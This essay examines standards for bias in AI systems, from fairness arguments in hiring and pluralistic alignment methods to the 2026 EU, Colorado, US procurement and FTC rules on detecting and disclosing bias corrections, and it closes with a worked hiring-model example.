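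Suppose an employer with a fixed number of jobs wants to hire productive people but also to help a disadvantaged group. Let θ be an applicant's predicted productivity, and let ψ be the weight society gives to outcomes for the applicant's group. Total welfare is greatest when the employer hires the applicants with the highest ψ × θ. If one applicant has a θ of 70 and a ψ of 1, and another from the disadvantaged group has a θ of 62 and a ψ of 1.2, the second scores 74.4 and gets the job. The weight changes who gets hired, but it gives the employer no reason to want a less accurate estimate of θ.

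The result holds even when the data are biased, as long as they contain some useful information. If managers rate women five points too low, an employer who knows this can add the five points back, but only if the model's data include each applicant's sex. In a college admissions example, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found that including race in the model could improve both fairness and efficiency.

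Deery and Bailey make a similar argument about language models. They distinguish descriptive accuracy (representing something as it is) from normative correctness (getting it morally right). They imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would be useless for identifying a robber, because it would blur the robbery. Similarly, a speech-recognition program has to transcribe a sexist remark exactly, or nobody could hold the speaker to account. But a chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must not give the same remark as its own answer. Because different uses call for different treatment, they usually prefer correcting the output to changing the model.

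Deery and Bailey do not claim that accuracy should always take priority. Google changed its image search to show more women among chief executives. This may weaken a stereotype, but it also hides evidence that few women get the job. They call this a dilemma, although they doubt that search results were accurate to begin with.

Bryson (2016), a computer scientist who studies how programs learn human biases, added a political reason for caution. When researchers proposed removing gender stereotypes from word vectors, she asked who should choose the new associations, and whether people want technology companies to set social norms. She agreed that good examples might improve how people talk, but she preferred to use AI to measure prejudice, so that people could change their culture deliberately rather than have software change it without their noticing.

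A model trained on web text may not be accurate to begin with. If the web under-represents some groups, as Bender and colleagues argue, a developer can't defend the model's associations as a faithful picture of the world. Deery and Bailey report a reply by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who thinks it at least as valid for a model to reflect how people use language in the training data. That aim is coherent, but accuracy about language use is different from accuracy about the world. Deery and Bailey had Google Translate put "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no separate words for "he" and "she", and then back into English. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse", which follows a common pattern in language but is wrong about John's brother.

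The economists' result also depends on people agreeing about which outcome to predict, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. The American health-care program went wrong in choosing that outcome, because it predicted costs instead of health. Kasy's complaint that definitions of fairness tend to encode the decision-maker's interests applies to this choice too. Friedler and colleagues showed that no one can tell from the data alone whether the data describe people as they really are.

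Separating prediction from decision works well for hiring, where an employer can see a score before acting on it. It is harder for a chatbot, which gives its answer directly to the user. A developer can still correct the output, but has to decide whether the 20 pictures should include one woman, seven or ten. This view is therefore a good guide to where to make a correction, but little help in deciding what it should be.

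### Prejudiced text as evidence

Historians and researchers who study hate speech have their own reason to want uncleaned data. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* describes several projects that depend on it. For example, Garg and colleagues traced historical racial bias through changes in word vectors, and Voigt and colleagues used signs of politeness to study racial bias in transcripts of police speech. Rewriting the rude sentences as polite ones beforehand would have hidden some of the officers' bias.

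This is a strong argument against destroying or altering the only copy of a text, but a weaker one against filtering, because a library can preserve racist newspapers without anyone using them to train a chatbot. A developer could archive the original collection and train the public model on a filtered copy. But pretraining a second model on the original would be expensive, so researchers may have to use the public one. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering can also make a model worse at detecting abuse. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a slur in an old letter needs a model that has learned what the word meant.

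### Neutrality between viewpoints

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, bluntly defends neutrality. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) quotes an op-ed in which he called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". The headline said that "debiasing" them means adding bias. The post's author asks what this could mean. Edenberg and Wood note in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* that computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists often mean different things by "bias". An algorithm has no ill will, but it can still treat groups unequally, as the health-care program did. Domingos has a stronger case when he says that a correction can itself be political, since people disagree about which differences between groups are unjust.

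A better argument for neutrality comes from political philosophy. People with different ideas of a good life have to live under the same government, which gives it a reason not to take sides between them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) points out that the same principles can apply to AI developers. A company whose chatbot talks to people of every political view could influence all of them, although none of them elected it. Goldberg criticizes Bender and colleagues on similar grounds. He thinks they treat some ethical views as settled when people still legitimately disagree about them, and that they should say so openly.

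It is hard to define neutrality, however, without first adopting some other standard. The tests of political slant have this problem, because someone has to choose which public to match, where the middle is or which sides to present. Two other definitions have it too:

- The model says nothing about disputed questions. But someone has to decide which questions are in dispute, and silence can favour one side. A chatbot that refuses to discuss whether employers discriminate against women helps those who would like people to stop asking.
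- The model treats mirror-image requests alike. If it writes a joke about men, for instance, it also writes one about women. This requires no opinion about the jokes, but it does require a decision that they are equivalent. Someone who thinks that jokes about women do more harm will reject that.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* reaches the same conclusion and adds the technical reason that training data and human ratings can contain a slant the developer never intended. But it also argues that developers can approximate neutrality, and that this is sometimes worthwhile. A chatbot that writes a campaign speech for one party and refuses to write one for its rival is slanted by almost anyone's standard, and a developer can fix that without a complete definition of neutrality.

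In pictures of chief executives, an even split looks neutral between men and women, while matching the workforce figure looks neutral between describing the world and trying to change it. A chatbot could ask the user which split they want. That would have avoided some of the mistakes in the Gemini case, where the model didn't follow people's requests. But many users won't want to answer a question before they get a picture, so the developer still has to choose a default.

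### Several standards at once

If no single standard suits everyone, a model could use more than one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of doing this:

- Overton pluralism: the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. If W(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, the model's output should be the whole of W(*x*), either as a list or combined into one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
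- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population would say yes to a question, so would the model in 70% of its answers.

If asked for a picture of a typical chief executive, an Overton-pluralistic model might explain the competing meanings of "typical" and show a picture for each. A steerable model would follow an instruction to match the Fortune 500. A distributional model could produce an unexpected result, because its pictures would reflect whom the population imagines as chief executives, including any stereotypes, rather than who holds the job.

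*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots' longer answers typically already include a few perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with separate models for different communities and another to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

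Some decisions, however, allow only one answer, such as whether a filter keeps or deletes a post. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such cases. A program is trained on a dataset that records who gave each label, and learns to predict how each of those people would judge a new post. The developer then decides how many seats on a "jury" go to each group of labelers. The program fills the seats at random with people from those groups, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this many times, and the median of the averages is the verdict.

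Suppose the post is a joke about an ethnic group. Members of the group would rate its harmfulness 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone else would rate it 1, and the developer deletes anything above 2. On a jury of ten with three members of the group, the average is (3 × 4 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 1.9, and the joke stays. If the group has five seats, the average is 2.5, and the developer deletes it. A developer who uses a jury must choose its makeup explicitly, whereas a plain majority vote hides that choice.

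But somebody still has to make the choice. Whoever assigns the jury seats can determine the verdict, and whoever defines W(*x*) decides which answers are reasonable. Steering raises a further problem, because the person who gives the instructions may not be the person at risk. A user who asks for racist jokes would be happy with the result, but the people the jokes target would not. It is also hard to check whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions that organisations make and found that, in one domain, models gave almost equally accurate answers despite differing greatly in how well they followed the intended decision process. A company that checked only the answers could not tell which values the model had applied.

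Supporters can reply that disclosing the choice of jurors is better than hiding it. If the jury's makeup is on record, a critic can swap jurors and see which verdicts change. This makes the developer's standard easier to challenge, but doesn't give critics the power to change it.

### Whether to build the system at all

For some critics, that lack of power is the main issue. In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum complain that experts' obsession with mathematical definitions of fairness has narrowed how lawyers, journalists and ethicists think about AI. They argue that bias is a social problem, and that treating it as a computational one obscures its causes. They also think that fixing bias can backfire. In their example, a facial recognition system works poorly on women of colour, and better training data would close the gap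 in accuracy but also make those women easier to track.

Blodgett and colleagues similarly criticize technical fixes, such as collecting a new dataset or training a better model, for assuming that the system should exist and leaving the decisions to its developers. Participatory projects can have the same weakness. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many invite people to improve a system's design but not to decide whether they want it. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the process in Allegheny County filtered out objections to the program's premise before participation began.

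On this view, even a perfectly chosen set of 20 pictures would not get any women promoted. Whether companies use such models to choose executives, and who profits from the models, might matter more.

The best answer to these critics is that rejecting a system leaves the decision to people, who also discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues compared hiring with and without an algorithm in a mathematical model. A prejudiced employer who decides without an algorithm can always claim another reason for rejecting an applicant. If the employer has to disclose the algorithm's data, training procedure and decision rule, a regulator can work out which characteristics predict productivity and require every employer to use them in the same way. In the model, this eliminates discrimination.

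Critics can point out that this result assumes the employer discloses everything, society agrees on what makes a good employee, and the groups do not differ in average productivity once their other characteristics are the same. Few systems come close to meeting these conditions. The result also does not apply to face recognition used for surveillance, where accuracy may be part of the harm. But it does show that someone who wants to abandon a biased hiring program should compare it with the managers who would replace it. For some uses, such as generating pictures for a textbook, it is also too late to ask whether to build the system, because the models are already widely available.

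### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. Bender and colleagues' claim that the web over-represents some groups is factual, and researchers can check it by finding out who writes online. Goldberg's claim that it is acceptable for a model to reflect language as people use it is about values, so people could still dispute it even if the training data were a perfect sample. The example of the chief executive raises both kinds of question under every view.

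| View | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Special weight for communities | Do pictures of male executives discourage women from seeking the job? | How much more should harm to those women count than other users' wishes? |
| Accurate models | What share of chief executives are women? | When should a picture show the world as it is? |
| Neutrality | Does the model treat mirror-image requests alike? | Which requests are mirror images? |
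| Several standards | Do the pictures match those a given population would choose? | Which population should the model match? |
| Whether to build | Would people discriminate less without the system? | Who should be able to reject it? |

People on several sides of this debate want more disclosure. Bender and colleagues want developers to document their data so that people can hold them accountable for harm. Rambachan and colleagues want regulators to be able to inspect an algorithm, and Goldberg wants researchers to state their ethical assumptions. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers disclose far less than this.

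## Laws and government rules that set rival standards

Governments have started to set competing standards on which biases developers must look for and which corrections they must disclose or avoid. The European Union requires developers of certain AI systems to look for bias in their data and reduce it. The US government wants to buy only language models that it considers ideologically neutral, and its consumer protection agency has proposed treating some undisclosed corrections as deception. The EU law binds every developer it covers, the US purchasing rule binds only companies that sell to the government, and the agency's proposal does not yet bind anyone.

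### The European duty to examine training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

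Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not name a fairness criterion, so a developer has to choose one and be ready to defend the choice. The article also provides little guidance on general chatbots, which are not normally classed as high-risk, so it doesn't settle how developers should filter a large pretraining collection.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force and postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

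Systems on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. If a company starts selling a hiring program to private employers in 2027 and never redesigns it, the program could therefore never have to comply with Article 10.

### Measuring bias without knowing people's groups

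A developer who wants to check a hiring program for ethnic bias needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. But unless an exception applies, EU data protection law forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer can test for bias against women more easily than for bias against Muslims.

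Guessing people's groups from their names or addresses avoids asking them, but it makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a program selects 30% of Group A and 20% of Group B, the groups are equally large, and the guess is wrong for one person in five in each group, whether or not the program selected them. The people labelled "Group A" are then 80% actual members of Group A and 20% members of Group B, so their selection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. For the people labelled "Group B", it is 22%. The measured gap is six percentage points, while the true gap is ten. Under the same assumptions, if the share of wrong guesses is *e*, the measured gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. Guessing also creates new sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide any.

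The AI Act has always contained an exception for this purpose. The original version, in Article 10(5), covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The 2026 amendments deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is "strictly necessary" and they meet conditions such as these:

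- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Nobody outside the company receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

Some of these conditions make bias harder to find. The ban on outside access seems to prevent a company from giving the data to independent researchers, who might notice what its own staff missed. Deletion is a problem if the bias returns, because the company would have to justify collecting the data again. Yang and colleagues found that X-ray models that were fair at one hospital were often less fair on data from elsewhere, and a hiring program may similarly change its behaviour when different people apply.

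The conditions also protect people, because a list of job applicants by religion or sexual orientation could do great harm if it leaked. Mondaq reports that in January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities supported the planned amendments' aim of making the Act easier to apply, but listed the use of sensitive data for bias detection among their main concerns. They said the changes must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

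For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a allows developers to collect sensitive data to look for bias if they meet its conditions, but does not require them to. A chatbot developer, for example, can avoid the legal risk by not looking for bias.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, companies using such systems had to adopt a risk management policy and assess each system's likely impact. Developers had to tell these companies about foreseeable risks of discrimination and summarise how they had managed the data.

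The law never took effect. After criticism from industry, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the department argued the law forced developers to discriminate, in breach of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On April 27 a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. Arnold & Porter explain that the court had not decided whether the law was constitutional, and acted because a new bill would probably replace the law. The governor signed that bill on May 14.

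The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It relies instead on the state's existing discrimination laws, which it applies to automated decisions. Companies no longer have to write a risk policy or an impact assessment. Most of the new duties concern disclosure:

- Developers must describe the categories of data they used for training, as far as they know them, and the system's known limitations.
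- Employers must tell applicants if software will materially influence a hiring decision.
- If an applicant is turned down, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played.
- The applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for a review by a person with the power to overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right to correct errors does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can therefore have a wrong graduation date changed, but not a score that a biased model calculated from accurate information. The human reviewer could still catch the biased score, but bias is rarely visible in a single rejection. The paired tests of hiring models needed thousands of applications to measure gaps of one or two percentage points.

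Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a problem first. The law divides blame between a developer and its customer according to their share of responsibility, and protects the developer if the customer used the system in a way the developer did not intend.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. PPC Land reports that the April order also covers any law amending the original, until the state has written its detailed rules and the court has ruled on the case.

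Other states have chosen different standards. Arnold & Porter report that Texas requires proof of intent for a discrimination claim, which would exclude many biases that models learn from data without anyone intending it. Connecticut does not let employers use automated decision-making as a defence against discrimination claims, but its courts can count testing for bias in an employer's favour. Connecticut law therefore gives employers a legal reason to look for unintended bias, while Texas law may not.

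### What the US government will buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models bought by federal agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

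The first principle is clear in some cases. A chatbot that answered a historical question with pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, like Gemini's, would fail it. The second is much harder to apply, because the results of tests for political slant depend on how the tester defines neutrality. The order also gives DEI as its example of a dogma, which supporters of DEI would not consider neutral. A company that teaches its model to make half of all fictional engineers women cannot be sure whether an official will treat this as correcting a stereotype or promoting an ideology.

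Under the order, developers may deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers only if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company could therefore publish its rule about engineers, or let users choose the proportions.

In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, on how agencies should put the principles into practice. On October 20, 2026 the Pentagon issued its own guidance, with templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose, inviting bids and writing contracts. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk, but they must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. The Pentagon accepts that a company reselling someone else's model will usually know less about it than the developer does. These rules could lead developers to tell agencies more about their training than most now publish, though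 the public might not see it.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, has also written a standard clause for buying language models, in force since October 19, 2026. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's purpose as protecting government data. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass most of the terms on to subcontractors that work on the model. The clause overrides the contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it.

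Industry had objected to neutrality terms in earlier drafts. It is unclear whether the final clause keeps them. Even if it doesn't, contractors would still be bound by the principles, because the executive order and M-26-04 apply to agencies' purchases. All these rules leave a company free to sell a different model to everyone else, but some companies might give private customers the government's version to avoid the cost of maintaining two.

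### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has proposed a standard that would apply much more broadly. In December 2025, another executive order told the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

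The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and PPC Land set out how the FTC applies this test to AI:

1. Companies tell people, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer. The statement cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
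2. People believe this and rely on the answers, even on medical and financial questions.
3. A company that trains its model to pursue some other goal, without saying so, breaks the promise and may therefore be deceiving its customers.

The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes do not count, because the company did not intend them. The theory also does not forbid a company to pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently enough to change what customers expect, which a sentence buried in the terms of service would not do.

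The theory applies to bias safeguards because developers change a model's outputs to prevent discrimination. The FTC is concerned about laws that penalise disparate impact, where a rule that treats everyone alike still harms one group more than another. A developer that fears liability under such a law may alter accurate predictions to even out the results. In the FTC's view, doing this secretly would deceive customers even if the developer only wanted to obey state law. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the agency said even training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law.

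The statement names Colorado as its main example and says the state's new law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado appeared to "coerce" companies into changing their models to advance the state's ideological objectives. That description fits the new law poorly, since the law mostly requires disclosure and otherwise applies existing discrimination laws. But companies can still be liable for discriminatory results, and the FTC argues that this pressures them to alter outputs.

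### The case for the proposal and the objections

The proposal addresses a real problem. People cannot see how a company has trained a model, and many don't check its answers. The statement cites a figure of over 90%, though it takes this from a magazine column about Anthropic's research. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because so many people now get their information through them. The Washington Post's test of chatbots showed that the complaint about political slant also has some basis. And the remedy looks mild, because a company can keep any safeguard it is willing to disclose.

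Others support only the attack on state laws. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that a patchwork of state rules is harmful. Companies generally cannot build 50 versions of a model, so the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country. But R Street also objects to "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government, and wants Congress to write a national framework. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that state laws raise free speech problems but urges the FTC to show restraint.

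The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and has filed a joint comment with the groups Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". To show that a company distorted an answer, officials would often have to decide what the undistorted answer was. Arnold & Porter expect companies to add that choosing a model's answers is editorial judgement protected by the Constitution, and that words like "objectivity" are too vague to enforce. The FTC would probably reply that it is punishing misleading advertising, which the Constitution does not protect.

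Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, supports that reply up to a point. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, reads the legal argument as covering companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs. That would let a company make its chatbot as progressive as it likes if it doesn't suggest otherwise. But the FTC thinks nearly every AI company does suggest otherwise, merely by selling its product as a tool for solving problems. Moriarty points out that the agency once refused to treat pure silence as deception, because the concept of deception would then have no limits.

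He also thinks the case against state laws is weak. Federal law can implicitly override a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. A company can obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing its adjustments, which rules out the first argument. Courts have narrowed the second argument, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticised it in an earlier job. The FTC didn't answer when Stateline asked which state and city laws it thought were breaking federal law.

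A future FTC could also apply the theory to other cases. Moriarty suggests it might apply to a chatbot that recommends its advertisers' products when users expect impartial advice. It could equally apply to a company that promises "truth-seeking" and then tunes its model to lean right.

Consumer lawyers and state officials criticize the proposal's idea of accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. This overstates the proposal, which concerns undisclosed changes, but the center is right that addressing bias need not reduce accuracy. State Attorneys General (2026) told the FTC that AI models are not inherently unbiased, and called the removal of unlawful bias "a Feature, not a Bug". A rule that treats a model's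 unaltered output as truthful would protect errors like the American health-care program's underestimate of Black patients' needs.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its proposed policy statement on July 31, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a database entry, lists the proposal as being processed since that date, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not create new legal duties by itself. The FTC would be telling companies how it intends to use a law that already binds them, and courts would decide whether the FTC was right.

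### One hiring model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer sells a program that scores job applicants. In a test with 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, the program recommends 300 people from Group A and 200 from Group B for interviews. The developer raises the cutoff for Group A and lowers it for Group B until the program recommends 250 from each. This satisfies demographic parity, but 50 people in Group A lose an interview because of their ethnicity, and 50 in Group B gain one.

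| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main question about the program |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 4a | Law; Article 10 covers hiring systems from December 2, 2027 | Did the developer look for prohibited discrimination, and was it strictly necessary to use data on ethnicity? |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Law; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Did the employer inform applicants, and do the results break existing discrimination law? |
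| Executive order of July 2025, M-26-04 and Pentagon guidance | Purchasing rules in force | If the program is a language model sold to an agency, does it contain a hidden ideological judgement? |
| GSA contract clause | Purchasing term in force | If a language model processes government data, does the contractor protect those data? |
| FTC statement | Proposal | Did the developer tell its customers about the adjustment? |

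In Europe, the developer could more easily justify testing for the gap than correcting it with separate cutoffs. It could argue that it needed real data on ethnicity to find the gap. But separate cutoffs require the program to know every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete such data once the bias is corrected. European equality law also restricts choosing people by ethnicity, so the developer might break one rule while trying to comply with another.

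Colorado's law would require the employer to tell rejected applicants what part the program played, which might lead someone in Group A to ask for a review. The law doesn't require equal selection rates, and whether the cutoffs are lawful would depend on ordinary discrimination law.

Federal discrimination law is a greater obstacle than any of the new rules. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from using different cutoffs for different races or sexes on employment tests. If a court treated the program's score as an employment test, the separate cutoffs would be illegal nationwide, even if the developer disclosed them. The Act also lets people challenge a selection method that disproportionately excludes their group and is not justified by the job, so leaving the original gap in place is risky too.

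The purchasing rules would probably not apply, because a simple scoring program is not a language model. If the developer used a language model to rank applicants for the Pentagon, the developer would have to give officials enough documentation to judge the adjustment. An official could well regard equal selection rates as an example of DEI.

The FTC's answer would depend on how the developer advertised the system. If the developer promised employers "the best candidates" without mentioning the cutoffs, that could count as deception under the proposal. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the law firm Steptoe's advice to companies, recommends checking such claims against what the system actually optimizes for and documenting decisions to steer it. Arnold & Porter doubts that a general notice that the system complies with discrimination law would be enough.

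The developer would have an easier time if it first looked for the cause of the gap. If it found that the program had learned from managers who underrated people in Group B, it could retrain the program on a better measure of job performance. The gap might then shrink without separate cutoffs, and the program would no longer need to know anyone's ethnicity once in use. European regulators could accept this as a correction of bias, and the FTC would find it hard to call a more accurate prediction a distortion. If a gap remained because the groups' qualifications really differed, the developer would still have to choose between the rival standards.
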